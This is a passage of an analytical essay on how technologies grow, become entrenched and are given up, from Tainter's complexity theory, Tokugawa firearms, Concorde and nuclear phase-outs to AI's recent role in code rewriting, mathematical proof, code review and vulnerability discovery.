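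Wilkinson's account closely resembles Arthur's chain of needs, except that it starts with a shortage. It also explains why people don't go back, since the resource behind the old technique has run out. But historians disagree about how widespread the shortage of wood was, and the economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on Britain's cheap coal and high wages, which made it profitable to replace workers with engines. Wilkinson's account also explains change in a crowded farming country much better than it explains the smartphone, which wasn't a response to any shortage.

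Arthur describes how individual designs grow more complex and can become hard to replace. Engineers push a technology until some part of it reaches a limit, then often get past the limit by adding parts, which he calls *structural deepening*. Frank Whittle's jet engine of the 1930s had a few hundred parts, while a modern jet engine has more than 22,000. Engineers usually find it easier to extend an old design to meet a new demand than to start again, so the old design can survive long after a better principle is available.

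The jet engine also shows how dependence on a technology can end. By the 1940s the largest piston engines for aircraft had 28 cylinders and 56 spark plugs, and Whittle's jet engine needed none of these. Adding parts kept engineers committed to the piston engine for years, but it also made the engine easier for a simpler design to replace. Airlines gave up the big piston engine, and people flew more than ever.

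### Tainter's theory of complexity

In *Social complexity and sustainability*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter (2006) applies a similar idea to whole societies. He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add specialists, officials, rules, equipment and information, and each addition takes labour, money or energy to maintain. People first try the solutions that work well and need few resources, so later ones tend to need more and achieve less. The basic research behind penicillin, for example, cost no more than $20,000, and the diseases that remain are much more expensive to cure.

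The table below uses invented numbers for a state that adds five layers of officials, one at a time.

| Layer | Yearly cost | Extra yearly benefit | Total benefit minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Fifth | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The return on each unit of spending falls from the start, but the second and third layers are still worth having, so diminishing returns alone are no reason for alarm. Tainter cites a Soviet study from 1924 in which the first two years of school raised a worker's skills by 14.5% a year, the third by 8% and the next three by 4–5% a year. Few people would conclude that children should leave after two years. The problem starts with the fourth layer, which costs more than it brings in. With all five layers, the state has a surplus of only 6, so an invasion that costs 10 will ruin it,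 whereas with three layers it could have paid.

Tainter argues that people add the fourth layer because each step looks like a reasonable response to an immediate problem, and the burden builds up slowly or falls on somebody else. Nero, short of money after wars and the fire of Rome, cut the silver in the main Roman coin from 98% to 93%. Later emperors kept cutting it, and after two centuries the coin was worthless. After the near-collapse of the third century, Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army, raised taxes and dictated people's occupations to keep what the empire already had. Peasants abandoned their land, and by 476 the western government could no longer pay its troops, who overthrew it.

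The eastern, Byzantine half of the empire survived the seventh century by simplifying. It had lost its richest provinces, so it halved its soldiers' pay, halved it again, and then gave them land to live on instead. It also merged much of the civil administration into the army. The state recovered and, after 840, nearly doubled in size. But cities had shrunk to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic. Tainter calls such deliberate simplification "truly rare". The states of early modern Europe took the more common course of paying for ever more expensive wars with new resources, first from their colonies and later from fossil fuels.

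Tainter also thinks a state can collapse into something simpler only if no strong neighbour is there to take it over. That would help explain why the western Roman empire fell apart while the eastern one, with Persia next door, could not. It also means that a country today can't escape the burdens of complexity by collapsing alone.

### Evidence for and against Tainter

Much of the direct testing has used computer models. In *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (2024), Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a society of 400 linked members, all of them labourers at first. Whenever a shock left too little energy per head, the society turned one labourer into an administrator, who made the labourers linked to them more productive but produced nothing themselves. The first administrators helped a great deal, but later ones helped less and then did harm. Eventually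 everyone was an administrator and production stopped.

In that version no administrator could ever return to labour. When Schunck and colleagues let members switch roles at random, an average of one switch per step was enough to make collapse unlikely. So the collapse depended on the ratchet, which they had built in and which they admit is questionable as a description of real societies. (Survival was no triumph either. In one run with frequent switching, slightly more than half the members ended up as administrators, and the society produced about half the energy it needed.)

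Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, modelled society as a chain of energy stocks, one of which stood for bureaucracy. Their model also produced declines, some fast enough to count as collapses, which they take as support for Tainter. But the model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* produces collapses from a different cause, as farming states break down when their elites run out of opportunities. About 30% of the simulated states fell this way, including all the largest empires, and neighbours annexed the rest. The models show that each theory is coherent, but we can't tell from them which one is right about Rome.

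The consequences of Tainter's argument are easier to measure for innovation, which people usually hope will let societies escape diminishing returns. In *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010), Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter used American patents to show that patents per inventor had fallen by more than a fifth in about thirty years, and concluded that optimism about future innovation may be unwarranted. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports a similar finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the number of Americans in research had grown more than twentyfold since 1930 while their productivity dropped.

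Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), however, describes a study of 45 years of patenting by American firms, which found that patents per unit of research spending and effort rose. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity also stayed fairly steady. Whether returns to research are diminishing therefore depends heavily on how people measure ideas and effort, which is a problem for a theory that treats diminishing returns as a general rule.

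The anthropologist Edmund Leach made a more basic objection in his London Review of Books review of Tainter's 1988 book on collapse. He thought the argument was circular, because Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity and then explains it by complexity. He also complained of factual errors and a "very non-random sample" of societies. Leach was too harsh about the circularity, since a society could in principle lose its complexity while complexity still brought good returns, but no ancient state left accounts that would let us check whether any did. Most collapses probably had several causes, as *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* points out. Tainter's theory is more convincing about why governments seldom simplify by choice than about why particular states fell.

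### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Rome and Byzantium are poor evidence about particular technologies, because they mostly added or cut soldiers and officials. Cases where people gave up a single device or skill are more informative, provided we ask what happened to the job it did. People *replace* a technology when they get the same job done in another way, and *abandon* it when they let the job go undone or accept a worse result. They *lose* it when they no longer know how to continue, without anyone having decided to stop. An authority may also *prohibit* a technology, and people may respond by replacing it, abandoning it or breaking the law.

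The most famous case of a society giving up a technology is Japan's retreat from firearms. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then deliberately went back to the sword. From 1607 the Tokugawa government, newly in power after a long civil war, concentrated gunmaking in one place and required official permission for every order. It then ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought Japan could do this because it was hard to invade and because its large warrior class valued swords and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a samurai.

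Historians such as Conrad Totman replied that peace is a better explanation. Large-scale fighting ended in 1638, and armies buy fewer weapons in peacetime. The government controlled guns but never came close to removing them. Japanese lords kept their arsenals and schools of gunnery. David Howell has shown that farmers also kept many guns, mainly to protect their crops from boar and deer, and that villagers in some areas had more of them than the samurai did.

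The critics are right that Japan neither fully banned guns nor abandoned them. Still, Japanese guns barely improved for two centuries while European ones changed greatly, and nobody conquered Japan in that time. This fits the view that competition forces societies to keep up only when rivals can reach them. Japan started buying and copying modern weapons within a few years of the American warships' arrival in 1853. Catching up was fairly easy because other countries had already developed the weapons.

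### Lost skills in Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, and their tools were much simpler than those on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the older layers of Tasmanian sites but none from the last 3,500 years or so, and fish bones disappear at roughly the same time.

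The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the population was too small to keep difficult skills going. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better by luck or talent, and a larger population has more of these. The change in average skill per generation is

−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577)

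where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. A skill lasts only if *N* is greater than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). For a fairly easy skill with *α*/*β* = 7, about 620 people are enough. For a harder one with *α*/*β* = 9, it takes about 4,550. An island of 4,000 people would keep the first and gradually lose the second, although nobody wanted to give it up.

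Laboratory experiments give the idea some support, since larger groups are better at preserving the skills needed for a complicated task. The Tasmanian case is much less certain. Dwight Read found that the toolkits of hunter-gatherers depend more on the risks of their environment than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) doubted that people usually copy the single best performer, as the model requires. Tasmanians may also have given up fishing by choice, rather than losing the skill, because hunting seals and wallabies and gathering shellfish was a better use of their time.

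Henrich's mechanism may matter more for small groups of specialists than for whole populations. The United States had about 300 million people when it had trouble making Fogbank, but hardly any of them had ever learned how to make it.

### The end of Concorde

Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from the 1970s until October 2003. A flight from London to New York took about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. They burned a lot of fuel, many countries would not allow sonic booms over land, and a crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people. Passenger numbers were poor after that, and Airbus decided to stop supporting the aircraft.

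Giving up Concorde was a real abandonment, because passengers went back to crossing the ocean at the old speed. It was easy because no other industry needed Concorde, and an airline that stopped flying it was at hardly any disadvantage, since its rivals flew ordinary jets too. The abandonment may not be permanent. The American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and later that year the US government ordered an end to its ban on supersonic flight over land.

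### Nuclear power phase-outs

Several countries have decided to do without nuclear power, with very different results:

| Country | Decision | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum | No reactors, but the government wants to allow new ones |
| Germany | Closed its last three reactors in April 2023 | No reactors, and dismantling continues |
| Taiwan | Closed its last reactor in May 2025 | None running, though the state power company wants to restart a plant |
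| Belgium | Passed a law in 2003 to close every reactor by 2025 | Repealed the phase-out in 2025 and kept two reactors, which can run until 2035 |
| Japan | Had shut down every reactor by 2013, after the Fukushima accident | Has restarted 15 |

Germany is the clearest case of a large country giving up a technology it had relied on heavily. Nuclear power supplied about 30% of its electricity in 2000. Germans still depend on electricity, but renewable sources now supply more than half of it, and coal, gas and imports cover much of the rest. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that in the first years after 2011, coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that air pollution accounted for most of the cost to society. Germany banned nuclear power and replaced it with other sources, which shows that a rich country can retreat from a major technology if it is willing to accept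 the costs.

Trade made such retreats easier. Italy gave up its nuclear reactors, but it has bought electricity from France for decades, and most French electricity is nuclear, so Italians still use some nuclear power.

Giving up a technology can also be hard to reverse. In January 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but by then the operators had been dismantling the plants for years. Demolition crews had blown up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, in Bavaria, the previous October. The United States never banned reactors but nearly stopped building them, and its builders lost much of their experience. When they completed two new ones at Vogtle, in Georgia, the project was seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Japan could restart so many of its reactors largely because it had mostly kept them intact.

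### AI and the cost of replacing a component

Software used to be a good example of lock-in, because a team that had written a large program in one language could rarely afford to move it to another. Bun, a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which automatically prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI did this in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some translating the code and others looking for mistakes, while Sumner supervised. At list prices it would have cost about $165,000. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.)

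Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to rewrite it, with no time for other improvements. It could easily have taken longer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because other people keep adding features to the original, which hardly changes in 11 days. Sumner says that until very recently the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun, and that the realistic alternative to a rewrite was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs forever.

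The port removed one dependence, but Bun still uses large C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. More importantly, the new version had to do everything the old one did. Sumner could check this because Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Few older technologies have such an exact description of what a replacement must do, and a power station takes years to build even if the design is free.

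The port also didn't make anyone less dependent on what Bun does. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and other companies have built products on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the Rust version in June 2026, and "barely anyone noticed", according to a comment that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. The change was meant to go unnoticed, since users wanted the same service from better code. Quick replacement may even make such dependence last longer. Frequent crashes might once have driven users to give up a tool like Bun, but its maintainers can now replace the code that causes them in less than two weeks.

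## Whether people combine technologies or only carry out the combining

In the Bun rewrite, a person decided what to do and AI did most of the work. When Arthur compared technology to a coral reef in *The Nature of Technology*, people made the decisions and did the work. He calls technology self-producing "providing we bracket human activity and take it as given", and denies that it is conscious or uses people for its own purposes.

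### What the proviso leaves out

If we take the people involved as given, we can say that almost anything builds itself. Every book draws on the words and ideas of earlier books, so by the same reasoning we could say that books write themselves.

Arthur borrows the idea of self-production from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who used it to describe living systems. A cell produces itself because the enzymes that build its parts are themselves parts the cell has built. Inventors aren't parts of technology in this way. The reef is an awkward comparison for the same reason. A living reef builds itself because it includes the coral animals. Arthur's stock of technology leaves people out, so it is more like the limestone the animals leave behind, which doesn't build itself.

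An explanation can still reasonably leave out something that hardly changes. Someone explaining why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't can take oxygen for granted. Human brains have probably changed very little since Roman times, so they can't explain why we have telephones and the Romans didn't, whereas the stock of technology can explain much of it. (Human activity has changed a great deal, including how many people do research and who funds them.) But the proviso can't help us decide whether technology would keep growing without people, because it assumes people are there.

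Elsewhere Arthur treats the human mind as essential. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) describes inventors who fix on a problem and search, often obsessively, for a principle, which is an idea for using some natural effect. The answer often comes suddenly, in a quiet moment, and always to one person rather than a team. He thinks inventors share a large store of techniques already mastered on smaller problems, and that they don't need genius. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, he says that technology creates itself with a great deal of human help, though he also says that technology drives economic history.

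These statements are consistent if "self-producing" refers only to where the parts come from. Arthur says that the long history behind an invention and the inventor's thinking are complementary explanations. But on that reading, "self-producing" adds little to the claim that people make new technologies from old ones, and we can't infer from it that people are just carrying out instructions.

### Five jobs that people do

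"Human activity" covers at least five jobs: noticing a need, finding a combination that might meet it, testing whether the combination works, deciding that this need matters more than others, and paying. Each job might require a particular person, anyone with the right skills, or nobody. The jet engine is a useful example because Arthur describes its invention in detail.

In the 1920s aircraft designers knew that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude, but that piston engines and propellers worked badly there. Any competent designer could have noticed the need for another form of propulsion. A machine can detect a fault, such as an overheating engine, but fixing the fault is a need only if somebody wants the engine to keep running.

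Finding the combination took much more skill. Frank Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a propeller driven by a turbine, and a fan driven by a piston engine. Then he thought of replacing the piston engine with a turbine. Hans von Ohain reached a similar design independently in Germany, so the jet engine didn't depend on Whittle. Even before recent AI, some fields didn't need a person to find the combination. Arthur's examples are combinatorial chemistry and synthetic biology, in which researchers combine components at random and test the results. His own logic-circuit program worked in much the same way.

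Machines can also do a lot of testing, once somebody has decided what counts as success. They are less help when a test fails for unknown reasons. Whittle's early combustion chambers overheated, lost their shape and filled with soot, and people had to work out why. Tests can also remove a need by showing that an expected problem won't occur. Starkweather worried that a laser would wear out the coating on the copier drum, until extensive tests showed that it wouldn't.

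People seem much harder to replace in choosing which needs matter, because a need has to matter to somebody. In *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book, Gordon (2010) complains that Arthur neglects this side of invention. Gordon expects more frantic development of anti-ageing creams than of cheap mosquito nets, and the difference has nothing to do with which parts are available. Arthur and Polak chose every need in their experiment when they wrote the list. Gordon guesses that the program never got much beyond 8-bit adders, and nothing on the list required it to.

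Paying can decide whether an invention happens at all. Whittle's patent lapsed in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee and the Air Ministry wouldn't pay it, though private investors backed him the following year. Some inventions need a much richer sponsor. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but it took a wartime government to turn the idea into a bomb. One of the methods for separating the right kind of uranium raised the ratio of useful to ordinary atoms by a factor of only 1.0043 at each stage. To get from natural uranium, about 0.7% of which is useful, to 90%, that ratio has to rise about 1,241 times, which takes at least

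ln(1,241) / ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,660 stages.

Several groups of physicists understood the basic idea by the late 1930s, but hardly anyone could have paid for 1,660 stages.

### Simultaneous invention

Von Ohain's engine is one of many cases in which people invented the same thing independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Hall and Héroult found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The triode, one of Arthur's main examples, is another case. De Forest's tube didn't amplify signals at first, but in 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, built circuits in which it did.

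In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls these "multiples". He takes them as evidence that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. If two people reach the same result independently, neither was necessary, because the other would still have reached it.

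Merton had gone further in a 1961 paper that the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle, including those that only one person seems to have made. For example, Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. Merton still thought geniuses were useful, because one of them could do the work of many less talented scientists.

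A list of multiples doesn't show how common they are. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that there is about an 8% chance someone will reinvent a given invention within ten years. But a study of patent disputes between 1998 and 2014 suggests a rate of only about 0.02% a year. If the original inventor had never lived and these rates stayed constant, the chance of someone else making the invention within a century would be 57% on the ten-year estimate and 2% on the patent-dispute estimate. These estimates are too far apart to show how replaceable the typical inventor is.

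A simple model shows what we should expect to see if discoveries are inevitable. Suppose that, on average, *μ* researchers working independently would make a particular discovery in a given period, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The chance that nobody makes the discovery is e^(−*μ*). Among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share that are multiples is

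1 − *μ*e^(−*μ*) / (1 − e^(−*μ*)).

| *μ* | Chance that nobody makes the discovery | Share of actual discoveries that are multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

If discoveries were nearly inevitable within the period, most of them would be multiples, meaning that more than one person made them independently. If only 2–3% are, researchers are missing about 95% of what they could have found. That estimate is probably too high, because people often drop a project when somebody else publishes first, so the multiple that would have resulted is never recorded.

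In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, counting papers that independently displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. They conclude that breakthroughs tend to be multiples, as Merton thought, but that the distribution has a long tail and doesn't fit a Poisson model. We would expect this if a few problems attract many researchers and most attract hardly any. But two papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery, so this method probably finds more multiples than a historian would.

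Historians also have trouble deciding what counts as the same invention, and the more loosely they define one, the more inventors it has. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used radio waves to prevent collisions at sea. It used the principle of radar, but the main British contribution to radar was a powerful source of microwaves, the cavity magnetron. John Randall and Harry Boot usually get the credit for it, although Hans Hollmann had received an American patent on one two years earlier.

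Even if every discovery were a multiple, made independently by more than one person, discovery would still need people. A bus that any of several thousand drivers could drive still needs a driver. Simultaneous invention shows that a second person could have replaced the first, but not that nobody was needed, because every case on Ogburn and Thomas's list involves at least two people. Merton took it as evident that individual men and women, not "the group", think up ideas.

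People may also be easier to replace in some roles than in others. Either Bell or Gray could have invented the telephone, but a different sponsor might have wanted something else. Such choices can have lasting effects because, as Arthur points out, if technologies had appeared in a different order, people would have built different things from them.

### Design and blind evolution

Some writers play down the role of inventors by comparing technology with living things, which evolved without a designer. *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (Brey 2008) examines three theories that make this comparison. George Basalla argues that objects such as hammers vary, resemble earlier hammers and compete to be used. But he says people deliberately create the variants and choose between them, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Joel Mokyr applies the comparison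 to techniques and the knowledge behind them, and he also thinks people do the choosing. Robert Aunger, more radically, thinks that ideas compete to occupy human minds, that even design involves random mutation, and that conscious purposes don't really drive the process.

Brey compares a designer to an animal breeder, who aims at certain traits but can't fully control the result. Once a product leaves the factory, its designer has even less control, because its success depends on sellers, buyers, regulators and luck. Designers can try to influence this by writing manuals or training users, but they have often found it hard to predict what will sell. Brey suggests that the best explanation depends on the question. A pan has a curved handle because its designer wanted it to be easy to grip. But designers' intentions can't explain technological change as a whole, because too many other things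 affect it.

This seems right, and it gives the most plausible sense in which people only carry out the combining. They can do all five jobs deliberately without anyone deciding where technology as a whole is going. Dafoe's theory of competition implies something similar.

Aunger's theory is less convincing. Even if ideas first arise in the brain by blind trial and error, a person then rejects most of them because they don't do what the person wants, whereas natural selection has no goal. Arthur adds that random changes to 1930s radio circuits would not have produced radar, because radar works on a different principle.

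### Finding and testing without people

Until recently, the replacement for an inventor was nearly always another person. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, solved it in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

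AI found the combination and software tested it, but people did the other jobs. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) describes how mathematicians had made the problem famous and how OpenAI paid for the work and assigned its agents to it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and mathematicians at OpenAI in its summary, and either can be correct, depending on which job is being credited.

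Most people don't think of a proof as technology, but AI could look for better algorithms in the same way. Suppose a system reduced the number of steps in a standard method from *n*² to *n*^1.999, where *n* is the length of a list. On a list of a million numbers, this would save just over 1% of the steps, even if the new method added no overhead, so nobody would need it to run a program faster. It could still matter greatly to researchers whose theories assumed that no better method existed. Earlier theory would create their need, much as better cutting tools created the need for a stronger lathe, but only people who care about that theory would find the need pressing.

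Mathematics suits AI particularly well because a computer can check a proof. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.03% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9997^10,000, or about 95%. (This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's agents probably shared their progress.) If somebody has to choose an attempt at random, the chance of success is still only 0.03%. If a computer can pick out a correct attempt, the failures don't matter, whereas engineers couldn't have tested 10,000 of Whittle's combustion chambers in four days.

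### Judging what matters

Much research has no exact test, so a model can go wrong in more ways. It might reuse existing ideas, stop at its first attempt, miss the key findings or rate its own output above better work by people.

Reusing existing ideas would be the least worrying of these faults, since Arthur thinks all inventors do it. A model that stops at its first attempt searches badly, and one that rates its own answer above a better one can't be trusted to test that answer. A model that misses the key findings has trouble deciding what matters. People can have these faults too, and when nobody has defined success exactly, the faults are hard to catch in anyone's work.

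AI has taken over some of the work of identifying needs. To prove something difficult, a system has to work out which intermediate results it lacks, just as Starkweather realized that the facets of the mirror had to line up. These needs arise within tasks that people have set. A model can also propose a new task, but it can't pursue that task unless somebody provides the computing power.

People still choose the main goal and pay for the work, so they are not yet in the position Butler predicted. But Arthur's proviso now sets aside less human activity. AI agents are themselves technology, so if they find and test a new algorithm, technology produces technology in a nearly literal sense.

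People also still decide whether a result meets the need. The Straits Times reports that some mathematicians are excited by AI's progress, while others worry that it will weaken human understanding. If mathematicians want to understand how fluids behave, and not just to know whether the equations can break down, a proof that nobody can follow meets only part of the need, and anyone who simplifies it helps meet the rest.

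AI may even give more control to whoever pays. A human inventor usually does several of the five jobs, and a mathematician who can solve a problem also has some say in whether it is worth solving. OpenAI would have had to persuade each of 10,000 mathematicians to drop other work to study fluid flow. Its agents had no projects of their own, so the company could choose the problem for all of them.

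## AI systems that create needs for more AI

A computer could check the proof that OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes problem. Most of what AI produces can't be checked that way, so somebody has to read it, and AI can now produce code, bug reports and job applications faster than people can read them. The obvious remedy is to use more AI to do the reading. If no other remedy works, AI that produces this material will create demand for AI that checks it, much as Arthur describes.

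AI isn't always the only remedy, though. It may be the cheapest of several, or just the one people tried first. If a fee, a limit on submissions or a few more staff would work as well, AI has created a need that doesn't specifically require more AI.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

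More developers were also contributing by then, so the total rose 3.1 times. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, which left each of them with about twice as many pull requests. AI took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

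People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, because the total tripled while the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. But the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, and much of the extra human review was cursory. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures don't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

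Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the large volume of code led people to use AI for review, rather than the reverse. The paper also reports a survey of developers, in which 79% used AI to help them understand pull requests, but only 13–23% let it write review comments on its own. Using AI for review also created some work for people, since 89% checked whether AI's comments on the code they were reviewing were valid.

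This company could have trained more reviewers or accepted a smaller increase in output instead of turning to AI. Its management created the shortage by setting a target for writing code and none for reviewing it. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a person reviewing them. AI was almost certainly the cheapest option, at least in the short run. Spending on the company's main coding tool, for all purposes, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month in nine months, but that is still a small fraction of an engineer's pay.

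Human review has held up better elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source repositories, mostly from prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Only 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI by the end of the study, so most of these projects had not yet faced anything like the company's flood.

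### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A flaw in a program may let an outsider read private data or take control of a computer. Attackers have to find a flaw and then *exploit* it, or work out how to use it. If attackers have a model that can do both, defenders have a reason to want one too, much as a rival's better gun created demand for better guns in Veblen's arms races.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organizations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Within a month or so they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

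Part of this increase may have come from people searching harder for flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence on its ability to find flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms after other AI tools had already checked the code.

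The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's more cautious view seems better supported, because Mythos did raise fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. A model that was better at exploiting flaws would also increase the need for repairs even if it found no more of them, because a flaw that was too awkward for most attackers to use becomes urgent once a model can use it.

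Patching has not kept up with the discovery of flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, according to a dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). By late November it had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the two sets of figures count the same things, the share patched rose from 6% to only 12% in six months.

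*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a bleaker count based on Anthropic's public ledger. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, a gain of 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since 8 September. It probably misses some fixes, since Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches and VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Nobody has checked many of the findings, either. Even so, no count suggests that projects are fixing flaws nearly as fast as AI finds them.

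The delay comes mostly from people's limited time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked only about 6,000. A checker has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. The software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to design a patch. This takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

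Organizations that can change their own code fix flaws much faster. Business customers used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The open-source projects may therefore need paid staff at least as much as they need better models.

Anthropic's main AI remedy for the shortage of checkers was OSS Scanner, which sends a model's reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, with no human review. At curl, the maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck. The service largely moved the work of checking to curl. Curl's code is an unusually hard test, however. When people checked 1,752 findings from other projects that the model had rated serious, 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious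 as it had estimated. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

Several remedies need no AI. Logs, stricter default settings and two-factor authentication limit the harm from unpatched flaws, and new code can be written in a safer language such as Rust. A project can also remove the incentive to send bad reports. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 because only about 5% of the reports it received in the first half of 2025 described real flaws, and many of the rest were AI-written nonsense. But Anthropic says that maintainers now receive high-quality reports from AI where they used to get mostly "slop". Deterring false reports does little to help a volunteer who has many real ones to handle.

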